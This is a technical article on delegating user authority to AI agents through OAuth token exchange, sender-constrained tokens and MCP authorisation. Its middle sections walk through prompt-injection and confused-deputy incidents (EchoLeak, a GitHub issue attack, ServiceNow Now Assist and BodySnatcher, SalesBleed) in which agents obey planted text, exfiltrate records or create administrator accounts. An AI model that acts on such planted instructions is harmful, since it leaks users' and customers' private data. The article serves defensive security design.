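  "aud": "hr.example",
  "client_id": "staff-agent",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "iat": 1796634600,
  "exp": 1796634660,
  "act": {
    "sub": "staff-agent"
  }
}
```

The `act` claim identifies the actor. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the personnel system can determine that the agent is acting for Maya. The system can apply her limits, log both names, and enforce its own rules for agents, such as allowing them to read records but never edit them.

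If the agent leaves out `actor_token`, it gets an impersonation token, with Maya as the subject and no `act` claim. The personnel system then treats the agent's requests as Maya's own. Her limit of 40 records still applies, as it does under delegation, so impersonation doesn't widen the agent's access. It does reduce accountability, because if the agent opens record 212 at three in the morning, the log may show that Maya opened it.

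A `client_id` claim, if the server includes one, still identifies the application that requested the token. It doesn't show that the application is using someone else's authority, and it can't list earlier applications.

### A second hop

Suppose the leave letter has to mention holiday pay, which the personnel system gets from payroll. The personnel system takes the token it received from the agent and exchanges it for one addressed to payroll:

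```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "maya-7291",
  "aud": "payroll.example",
  "scope": "payslips.read",
  "exp": 1796634670,
  "act": {
    "sub": "hr.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "staff-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the personnel system. Nested inside it is the previous actor, the agent. Another hop would add a new outermost `act` containing both.

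RFC 8693 requires payroll to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Payroll can log that an agent took part, but it must not refuse the request because `staff-agent` appears in the inner claim. If the company wants to keep agents away from bank details, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, or the personnel system has to turn the agent down before calling payroll. The Singularity operating system, by contrast, let an access list match the whole chain of principals.

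The RFC also doesn't guarantee that the history will be there, because the authorisation server decides whether to name an actor at all. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds the same inconsistency between kinds of token. Some products set their own rules. An early-access feature of Auth0, a commercial identity service, keeps the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, and allows at most five hops (*Agent Identity in Tokens*).

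### Permission to act

While `act` records a delegation that has happened, a related claim called `may_act` gives permission for one in advance. The token that the portal sends with Maya's request could include:

```
"may_act": {
  "sub": "staff-agent"
}
```

When the agent asks for an exchange, the authorisation server can compare this claim with the identity in `actor_token`, or with the client's own identity if there is no actor token. If an expenses tool obtained the same token and tried to exchange it under its own name, the server could refuse because the claim allows only `staff-agent` to act for Maya.

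The RFC requires neither the claim nor the check. The claim also identifies only a party, not a task, so an agent that has taken instructions from a stranger's email still passes the check as `staff-agent`.

### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Many companies already do something similar through Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The portal calls the agent with a token addressed to the agent. The agent sends that token to Microsoft's token endpoint, along with its own credentials, and asks for a token for the next service. Microsoft checks both and issues the new token. In Maya's case the request would look roughly like this:

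```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
client_id=staff-agent
client_secret=[the agent's secret]
assertion=[the token the portal sent for Maya]
scope=hr.example/records.read
requested_token_use=on_behalf_of
```

Microsoft's flow serves the same purpose as RFC 8693 but uses different messages. It builds on OAuth's older option of using a JWT as a signed statement about a user. Entra rejects an RFC 8693 request with the error `unsupported_grant_type`, according to Tyk, which makes software that routes and protects API calls. Software written for one flow needs to be adapted for the other.

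| | RFC 8693 | On-behalf-of flow |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's token goes in | `subject_token` | `assertion` |
| The agent is identified by | `actor_token`, its client credentials, or both | Its client credentials |
| The next service is named in | `audience` or `resource` | `scope` |
| Audience of the incoming token | Each deployment decides | Must be the application making the request |
| Whom the request can be for | Any party the server accepts | Users only |
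| Actor in the new token | `act`, which can nest | `azp` or `appid`, for one application |

Microsoft's rule on the incoming token's audience usefully limits which tokens a service can exchange for access to another service. If the portal sends the agent a token meant for Microsoft Graph, the API for mail and files, the agent can't exchange it for access to anything else.

Consent is more awkward, because the agent has no page on which to ask Maya whether it may call the personnel system. The portal has to get her approval for both steps when she signs in, before anyone knows what the agent will use the second call for. The personnel system may also require a stronger sign-in, such as a code from her phone. Microsoft then refuses the exchange with the error `interaction_required`, and the agent must pass this back to the portal so that Maya can respond. If the agent is working overnight,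 the job waits until she does.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* adapts the procedure to AI agents. The agent presents one token that identifies itself and another that identifies the user. Microsoft checks that the agent's token belongs to an agent descended from the application named in the user token's audience. These agents cannot open a sign-in page, so an administrator approves their permissions in advance on a shared template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, `oid` in the resulting token identifies the user, and `azp` or `appid` identifies the agent.

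### From 10,000 records to 40

The agent should be able to do something for Maya only if three conditions hold at once:

effective rights = U ∩ S ∩ A,

where U is the set of things Maya may do, S is what the granted scope covers, and A is what the company lets this agent do for anyone. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* states the rule with two sets, the user's permissions and the application's, and calls their overlap the effective permission. It helps to separate the scope from the agent's own limits, because the scope may change with each token while the company can keep the agent's limits fixed.

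Maya can read 40 personnel records, so U contains 40. The scope `records.read` could apply to any record, so S contains 10,000. A also contains 10,000 if the company has set no special limits. The intersection is Maya's 40 records. If the company barred the agent from records with open disciplinary cases, and two of Maya's 40 had one, the agent could read only 38 for her, although she could still open all 40 herself.

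The result depends on the user. For someone in the personnel office who may read everything, the intersection is all 10,000 records, the same as for the agent's old account, so a hostile email to that person puts every record at risk.

The authorisation server can apply S and A when it issues the token, by narrowing the scope or refusing the exchange. It usually can't apply U, because neither the server nor the token has a list of the 40 records Maya manages. The personnel system therefore has to look up `maya-7291` and enforce her rights on every request. RFC 8693 doesn't ensure this, since it leaves the security properties of the tokens to each deployment.

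Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* states that "granting a scope isn't enough." In its example, a user called Alice opens a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, through an application. OneDrive separately checks whether the application has the `Files.Read` scope for Alice and whether the file is in her own drive. The request succeeds only if both checks pass. If the application has the scope but the file is in someone else's drive, OneDrive refuses because Alice has no right to it. If the file is hers but the application lacks the scope, OneDrive refuses because nobody has allowed the application to read her files.

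The same two checks decide how much the agent can reach when it works for Maya:

| What the agent presents | What the personnel system does | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | Applies the account's rights | 10,000 |
| The portal's token, forwarded | Checks the audience | 0 |
| The portal's token, forwarded | Ignores the audience, applies Maya's rights | 40 |
| An exchanged token | Checks the scope, ignores `sub` | 10,000 |
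| An exchanged token | Checks the scope and applies Maya's rights | 40 |

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make. The personnel system may read its database through a single account that can access every record, as many applications do. If its programmers validate the token but don't restrict the query to Maya's team, the personnel system becomes the confused deputy. The request would still look legitimate in the logs, which would show a valid token naming both Maya and the agent.

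Token exchange also achieves little if the agent can still use its old account for the same work. The company has to remove that account's access to the 10,000 records, or reserve the account for a separate process that takes no requests from Maya or her inbox.

Few companies will want the user's identity on every call. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes an agent with four tool servers:

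- The document server receives an on-behalf-of token for the employee, so it can return only what that employee may read.
- The mail server receives one for whoever approved the message. The agent can only propose an email. After approval, the application's backend obtains the token and sends the message, so the agent never holds a credential for mail.
- For BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, the agent uses its own identity, because its tasks read a fixed set of tables.
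- An outside company's ticketing service receives a token that the employee has approved there.

Stevens notes that an agent compromised by prompt injection still can't read documents its user couldn't, provided the document server enforces its access rules. However, anyone who takes control of the backend that obtains the tokens can impersonate any recently active employee to the company's own servers.

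### Tokens tied to a key

The exchanged token in these examples is a bearer token. The company can make it useless to a thief by tying it to the agent's private key with mutual TLS or DPoP. Such tokens are called sender-constrained in OAuth.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use the encrypted connection itself. On an ordinary secure connection only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the agent presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of that certificate in the token:

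```
"cnf": {
  "x5t#S256": "[hash of the agent's certificate]"
}
```

When the agent calls the personnel system, it uses the same certificate. The personnel system hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request.

Mutual TLS is hard to use in some settings, notably applications that run inside a web page. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published a method in 2023 that works above the connection. The agent signs a short JWT for every request, and the personnel system checks it against a public key whose hash is in the token. To read record 212, the signed part might be:

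```
{
  "jti": "b81f20c4",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "hr.example/records/212",
  "iat": 1796634610,
  "ath": "[hash of the access token]"
}
```

The proof's fields hold a unique identifier, the request's method and address, the time and a hash of the token. Someone who steals both the token and the proof can at most repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time, and a server that stores used identifiers can block those requests too.

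Both methods also prevent the agent from simply forwarding the user's token. If the portal's token is tied to the portal's key, the agent can't use it at the personnel system and has to exchange it for one tied to the agent's own key. Microsoft's documentation for the on-behalf-of flow, however, lists bearer tokens as the only supported type, while Auth0's exchanged tokens can include a DPoP key.

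Fett and colleagues regard this kind of binding as more robust than audience checks, which they say have proved too cumbersome for many deployments. Both protect against a dishonest service that tries to replay a token elsewhere. But if the agent itself sends a token to the wrong service, only an audience check gives that service a reason to refuse it.

Neither method helps when the rightful holder misuses the token, as Maya's agent does if it obeys the stranger's email. Prompt injection causes this misuse with ordinary text, and hostile code can do something similar in a browser. An attacker who gets such code into a web page can make the page's own application sign requests, even if nobody can copy the key. Fett and colleagues conclude that there is probably no feasible defence against this attack at this level and declare the threat out of scope.

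They do address a narrower abuse by a legitimate user. A bank employee could sign proofs with future dates on a bank computer, copy them to another machine, and use them later outside the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value that it supplied. The employee must then use the bank's computer but can still send any request the token permits.

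A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not its body, where a payment's amount would normally be. Developers can add more fields to the signature, which would expose any change to the amount after the agent signed. But if injected text has already led the model to write the wrong amount, the agent will sign that amount.

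## 2023 onwards: agents read untrusted text while holding credentials

Text the agent reads can change what it signs because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream. When Maya asks the agent to go through her morning's email, the software around the model assembles one long input from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, Maya's request and, once the agent has fetched them, the emails. The software can label each part, and developers train models to give the labels weight, but the labels don't restrict the model the way file permissions restrict a program. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore shape the next tool call, just as Maya's request can.

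Databases have a similar weakness when an application pastes a visitor's text into a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as part of the command. Models can't use this fix because they have no separate channel for untrusted text.

The model also has far more freedom than Hardy's compiler. A Tymshare user could choose the name of an output file, but the compiler's code fixed nearly everything else. An agent's model chooses which tool to call and what to put in each argument. The stranger's attack on Maya might run like this:

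1. Maya asks for a summary of her new messages.
2. The model calls the mail tool, and the software runs the call with Maya's mail token. The messages join the model's input, including one from the stranger that asks for her team's records.
3. The model writes a call to the personnel system and fills in the record numbers.
4. The software attaches a token for Maya, addressed to the personnel system, and sends the request.
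5. The model writes an email to the stranger with the records in it, and the software sends that too.

In step 4 the software picks the token according to the tool in the model's call. It has no information about which sentence led to the call, so it applies Maya's authority whichever sentence it was. This is ambient authority again, even though the token specifies a user, a scope and an audience.

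### The first account, in 2023

Researchers first studied prompt injection mainly as something users did by typing into a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that anyone who can place text where an application will retrieve it can also try to steer the model. They called this indirect prompt injection.

They tried it on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built themselves around GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, except that the attacker needs little technical skill. An attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps.

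Much of the damage Greshake and colleagues demonstrated or foresaw involved misleading the user, for example with a false summary. But they also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages, which is authority an attacker would want to use.

Researchers have since demonstrated such attacks on several widely used products. The cases below show that the attacks were possible, but not how often criminals used them, and most of those who discovered them sell defences against such attacks. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents.

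### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching that person's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. In January 2025 the security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this access by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack:

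1. The outsider sends a message whose instructions seem to be meant for the employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't recognise them as instructions to a model.
2. The message covers many ordinary office topics, which makes Copilot likely to retrieve it when the employee asks about one of them.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive material from the rest of its input and puts it in the address of an image.
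4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page blocks images from unfamiliar sites but allows a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. That service passes the data to the attacker.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question for the attack to work. Outsiders could not use Copilot's interface, and the attacker had no right to the company's data, yet anything in the model's input could leak, including earlier conversation and retrieved files. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

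Ravia compares the model to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The outsider's email is like a less privileged program that uses the binary to reach protected files. Hardy's compiler was in the same position as the model. The Teams service in step 4 was also a confused deputy, on a smaller scale, because the page trusted it and the attacker chose what it fetched.

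### A bug report on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lets an agent work with a user's repositories through the user's account. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, usually a bug report or a request.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account that began with instructions planted in an issue on a public GitHub repository. The repository's owner asked an agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent read the planted instructions, fetched material from the owner's private repositories, and published it in a pull request to the public one. The stranger who filed the issue had no access to the private repositories but could now read the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's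 salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs observed that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

The discoverers said GitHub could not solve this with a patch to its server. The requests carried the owner's credential and were for repositories the owner could read, so the server had no grounds to refuse them. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a partial measure. Its server now scans tool calls to public repositories and by default blocks those that contain an exposed secret. The scan can catch a password or an API key, but not private information such as a salary.

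### Two routes through ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow's software for help-desk tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who starts the interaction, which is what token exchange is meant to allow. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, found in 2025 that a junior user could still use an administrator's rights.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into a team and let them find one another, so an agent that couldn't finish a task could recruit one that could.

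A junior user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, filed one with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, that agent brought in the second. Together they read a ticket the junior user had no right to see and copied its contents into that user's own ticket. In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a user administrator rights and, where email was available, to send data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

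The access list worked correctly in the narrow sense that it admitted the administrator and would have refused the junior user. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello found this alarming but agreed about the cause, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool and that companies put harmless agents and powerful ones in separate teams.

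The agent stayed within the rights of the person it was working for in all three cases so far, but it exceeded them in BodySnatcher, another ServiceNow flaw that Costello found.

ServiceNow lets employees reach its chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. The outside program authenticates itself with a fixed secret, an alternative to OAuth, and then identifies the user. For a new set of connections intended for AI agents, ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. These connections also accepted an email address as enough to identify the user. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's address could therefore use the chatbot as that administrator, without going through the company's sign-in page or second factor.

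AppOmni judged that the impersonation alone would have done little harm. The outsider could send a misleading request to support staff but would not receive the replies. The danger came from an undocumented way to start AI agents over the same connection. One agent, which ServiceNow supplied to all customers with the product, could create records in any table. Costello used it to create an account and make it an administrator.

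The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Human approval protects a system only if the right person gives it, but the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the outsider posing as the administrator. The outsider couldn't see the question but could still answer yes.

Nobody needed to plant text in a document here, because the outsider could instruct the agent directly. The formal condition from the first section, which compares the rights of the user and the agent, also shows what went wrong. If the user is the outsider, then

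(outsider, account table) ∉ R and (agent, account table) ∈ R,

and the agent is a confused deputy. ServiceNow's software, however, had recorded the administrator as the user, and the administrator was allowed to create accounts. Any check that compares the agent's actions with the user's rights depends on having the right user.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the agent. ServiceNow's advisory the following January listed the versions containing the fix, and The Hacker News (2026) put the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The entry at GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges and records no known exploitation.

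AppOmni called the repairs "point-in-time fixes" because customers may have built similar connections of their own. It advised requiring a second factor before linking an outside identity to an account. Requiring a signed token from the company's identity provider would also have helped, because an outsider who knows an administrator's email address still can't put the administrator into the token's `sub` claim without invalidating the signature.

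### A sales form at Salesforce

Many companies have a web form where prospective customers leave their details. Salesforce's software for managing customer records can copy each submission straight into those records. The company's Agentforce agents then read these records during ordinary work.

In September 2026 Zenity Labs published an attack on this arrangement called SalesBleed. An outsider submits the form with hidden instructions, and an agent that later processes the record looks up other customers and sends their details out. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker needed no Salesforce login and no employee had to click on anything. Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts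 and contacts.

The data left through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name reveals it to whoever runs the DNS server responsible for it, so an attacker can hide data in the name. This got past Salesforce's Trusted URLs control, which is meant to remove links to unapproved addresses.

Salesforce had enforced that control in 2025 to stop ForcedLeak, an earlier prompt injection attack on Agentforce described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Capsule Security then reported that attackers could use public forms to extract data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register. On 18 August 2026, Salesforce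 finished fixing the flaw that SalesBleed used, which Zenity had reported in June.

The SalesBleed and ForcedLeak repairs closed routes by which data could leave. But an agent that reads a hostile form can still access the customer records, so a new route out would expose them again. Zenity made a similar point about any agent that reads outsiders' submissions, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data.

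### Prompt injection or confused deputy?

One could object that most of these cases are plain prompt injection and that Hardy's compiler adds nothing to the explanation. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained EchoLeak without it, calling the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. A system is open to this kind of theft if it combines what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This explanation doesn't depend on whose permissions the system uses, and the employee in EchoLeak was entitled to everything Copilot retrieved.

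Under the formal condition, an agent is a confused deputy only if the authenticated user lacks permission, which supports the objection. Keeping the problems apart also matters in practice, because a company that calls both "confused deputy" may take away the agent's account with 10,000 records, start passing Maya's identity, and wrongly believe it has dealt with the stranger's email.

Still, prompt injection is a method of attack, while confusing a deputy is one possible result, and either can occur without the other. If a web page tricks a chatbot into giving a false summary, that is prompt injection, but nobody gains access to anything. BodySnatcher was a confused-deputy flaw that required no planted text. Manifold Security described another in July 2026, in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, another browser extension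 could forge the click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because the assistant didn't check whether the click came from a person.

The stranger's email to Maya belongs in both categories, because planted text lets the stranger use her permissions. It also fits Karp's definition of a confused deputy.

The organisers of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, had to make a similar distinction in 2026 when they added a category for coding agents. They excluded manipulated outputs that "do not cross security boundaries", according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). Contestants had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent using material they controlled, such as a web page or a repository. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Rashidi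 distinguishes between an attacker getting a model to choose an action and the surrounding system allowing that action, and notes that the attacker gains nothing from a successful injection if the system refuses the action.

The objection is right that passing the user's identity doesn't stop planted text. But Hardy's account suggests testing whether the person whose words led to a tool call could have made that call directly. Ravia proposes something close to this for Copilot, arguing that an "underprivileged email" from outside should have no bearing on internal data. Under this test, the stranger could not obtain any of Maya's records through the message.

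The test is hard to apply because a tool call written by a model may depend on Maya's request, the stranger's email and the company's instructions all at once, and the call doesn't record how much each contributed. The origin tracking that Rajani and colleagues used therefore doesn't carry over easily. A cautious system could treat everything the model writes after reading the email as coming from the stranger, but that would block much of the work Maya wants done.

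### What passing Maya's identity protects

The incidents differ in how much a verified user identity would have helped:

| Incident | Whose access the agent used | Who steered it | Would a verified user identity have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee's | Anyone who could send an email | No, Copilot already searched the employee's own data |
| GitHub | The repository owner's | Anyone who could file a public issue | No, the agent already used the owner's account |
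| Now Assist | The administrator's | A junior user | No, the agents already ran as the administrator |
| BodySnatcher | The administrator's | An outsider posing as the administrator | Yes, the outsider would have failed the check |
| SalesBleed | The agent's access to customer records | Anyone who could fill in a web form | Perhaps, if the employee could see fewer records than the agent |

At Maya's company, token exchange cuts the number of records the stranger can reach from 10,000 to 40 if the personnel system applies Maya's rights, though the stranger still shouldn't be able to reach any.

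The figure of 40 applies to one email and one recipient. If the company has 250 managers, each responsible for 40 people with no overlap, a stranger who emails all of them is trying to get 250 × 40 = 10,000 records, the same number as before. The attack now has to succeed 250 times, which gives the company more chances to notice it, but sending 250 emails takes almost no effort. Emailing one person in the personnel office who is allowed to read every record would be even simpler.

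Other protections from earlier sections help to varying degrees. If the token's scope is `records.read`, the stranger can't get the agent to change a salary. A 60-second lifetime does little, because the agent can exchange Maya's original token for a new one whenever the model makes another call. The log will correctly list Maya as the subject and the agent as the actor, but the stranger won't appear in it, so an investigator would have to find the email and connect it to the calls.

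A personal assistant gains even less from identity passing, because its user is normally entitled to everything in the connected accounts, so there are no records like the other 9,960 to exclude. If Maya connects her own mailbox, an attacker who manipulates the assistant could reach all of it, unless she grants the assistant narrower access.

These assistants became common in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI followed with Dots later that month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send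 email and make purchases without being asked. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things the two products can access. An assistant that can browse the web, read a private mailbox and send messages has all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

Asking the user to approve each action would catch some attacks, but the GitHub case suggests that people tire of it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, and only 49% can audit everything their agents do.

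Another option is to prevent a single session from combining untrusted text with access to private data. Invariant Labs suggested this for GitHub, with a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. An agent that has read a stranger's issue in the public repository then can't open a private one. Maya's company could similarly refuse the agent a personnel token in any session where it has read outside mail, so the stranger's email couldn't make it fetch records. But the agent could also no longer read a letter from a former employee's new landlord and draft a reply from the personnel file. Maya would have to open the file herself, or copy the relevant part of the letter into a new session and check that it contains only what she means the agent to read.

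## November 2024 to July 2026: the Model Context Protocol adopts OAuth

In the GitHub attack, the agent reached the owner's private repositories through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and service. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

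The protocol has three roles, called host, client and server. The host is the application Maya uses, here the company's agent. It runs an MCP client for each server it connects to. An MCP server offers tools, and either does the work itself or calls another service. Suppose the company puts an MCP server at `hr-mcp.example` in front of the personnel system, with a tool called `get_record`. When the model writes a call to that tool, the client sends it to the MCP server, which fetches the record from `hr.example`.

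Maya's company registered its agent with the authorisation server in advance. Many MCP connections are made without prior registration, because a user can connect a host to a server that the host's developer has never heard of, and the server's operator may know nothing about the host. Most changes to MCP's authorisation rules address this problem. The project that maintains the protocol publishes the specification under the same name and uses dates as version numbers.

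### From no sign-in to one at every server

The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that authentication and authorisation were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. A developer connecting the personnel system could give the MCP server a fixed key to an account that can read all 10,000 records, and accept requests from anyone who could reach the server.

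The March 2025 revision added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). When a request has no token, a server that requires authorisation now returns status code 401, and the client begins the authorisation-code flow. Every client must use PKCE.

The Model Context Protocol's March specification gave an example in which the MCP server was also the authorisation server. The client removed the path from the MCP server's address and looked there for a description of the sign-in endpoints. If it found none, it tried `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on the same host.

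This suited a small standalone service but not a company that already had an authorisation server. The text offered such companies a two-token arrangement, in which the MCP server sends Maya to `login.example`, receives a token there, and then issues its own token to the agent. The MCP server has to store both tokens, record which belong together, and check that the first is still valid before accepting the second. That is a lot of security code for someone who wants to publish one tool, and attackers can exploit a version of this arrangement to skip the user's consent.

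The March text also recommended dynamic client registration, because a client can't have a complete list of servers in advance and registering by hand would put users off. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to the registration endpoint and gets a `client_id` back. The authorisation server receives only what the client claims about itself, so any program can register as "Staff Agent".

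### June 2025: tokens for one server only

The next revision made the MCP server an ordinary OAuth resource server. MCP servers no longer had to issue access tokens or authenticate users, because a separate authorisation server did both (Parecki, 2025). The company could use `login.example` for MCP as it did for everything else.

To help the client find the right authorisation server, each MCP server publishes a short document, called protected-resource metadata, that lists the authorisation servers it accepts. A hostile MCP server can list any authorisation server, including the company's. Suppose Maya connects the agent to an attacker's translation server, whose document lists `login.example`. She sees her company's genuine sign-in page, and the agent sends the resulting token to the attacker, who tries it on `hr-mcp.example`.

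The project added resource indicators to prevent this, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2025). The client must use the `resource` parameter to name the MCP server it intends to call, both when it sends Maya to sign in and when it redeems the code. This restricts the token's audience to that server, as RFC 9700 recommends for protection against counterfeit services, so `hr-mcp.example` must reject the attacker's copy.

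The defence works only if the authorisation server supports the parameter. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to send it regardless. If the authorisation server ignores it, a strict MCP server may refuse the token, while a lax one may accept a token that an attacker has replayed.

### November 2025: a web address as the client's name

Dynamic registration still left authorisation servers with no good way to tell unknown clients apart. The November 2025 revision recommended client ID metadata documents instead. The problem is older than MCP, and IETF slides give the example of apps that connect to self-hosted services such as Mastodon and WordPress, which have no central server where a developer could register.

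The client publishes a document on its own website and uses the document's address as its `client_id`. For the company's agent it might contain:

```
{
  "client_id": "agent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Staff Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["agent.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
  "jwks_uri": "agent.example/keys.json"
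}
```

When the authorisation server receives this `client_id`, it fetches the document and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly and that the document lists the request's redirect address. It then shows Maya the client's name. An attacker can write "Staff Agent" in another document but can't publish that document at `agent.example`. The proposal behind the change distinguishes open servers, which accept any client with such an address, from protected servers, which accept only clients from domains they trust.

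A domain proves less about an app on Maya's laptop. Such apps often receive the authorisation code at `localhost`, an address for the user's own computer. A malicious program on the laptop can present the genuine app's `client_id`, listen at `localhost` and collect the code when Maya approves. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that she would see the genuine app's name. Authorisation servers must display the redirect address's hostname and should add a warning, but neither helps Maya tell the two apart, because the genuine app also uses `localhost`.

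Fetching the document can also make the authorisation server a confused deputy. The server may be able to reach administration pages inside the company's network that an outsider can't. If the outsider supplies the address of one of those pages as a `client_id`, the server requests the page.

MCP clients have the same weakness, because a hostile MCP server can put internal addresses in its metadata. A client running in a cloud data centre might fetch credentials from the cloud's internal metadata service and then reveal them in an error message. The recommended defences include blocking private network addresses, a measure similar to the list of forbidden file names Hardy rejected for the compiler. *Security Best Practices* advises developers not to write such filters themselves, because attackers can disguise an address by encoding it differently.

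### July 2026: checking who issued the code

An MCP client may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker needs to control only one of them to attempt a mix-up attack. Suppose Maya uses a desktop agent that identifies itself with a metadata document and has no secret. She connects it to an MCP server whose authorisation server, `evil.example`, belongs to an attacker:

1. The agent opens Maya's browser at `evil.example`, with a PKCE challenge in the request.
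2. `evil.example` redirects the browser to `login.example`. It keeps the agent's `client_id` and challenge but changes `resource` to `hr-mcp.example/mcp`.
3. Maya signs in on her company's real page and approves the request.
4. `login.example` sends a code back to the agent.
5. The agent started this sign-in with `evil.example`, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier there.
6. The attacker redeems them at `login.example` and receives a token for Maya's personnel records.

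PKCE fails because the agent itself hands over the verifier, and the resource indicator does too because the attacker rewrites it before the honest server sees it.

The July 2026 revision requires clients to check the issuer, using an existing OAuth standard, RFC 9207. In step 4, `login.example` adds an `iss` parameter containing its own name. The agent recorded `evil.example` as the issuer before opening the browser, so the two don't match and it discards the code. The release candidate's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the check as a low-effort defence against a kind of attack that is more common when one client connects to many servers.

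To ensure that the recorded name is genuine, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) also requires a client to reject metadata whose `issuer` differs from the issuer it used to build the metadata's URL. Otherwise, metadata from `evil.example` could list `login.example` as its issuer, and the later comparison would succeed.

Authorisation servers don't yet have to send `iss`. If a reply lacks it, the client rejects the reply only if the server it recorded had advertised that it sends `iss`. In a mix-up attack, the client has recorded the attacker's server, which can omit that advertisement. Maya is therefore protected only if `login.example` sends `iss`. The project expects to require it in a later revision.

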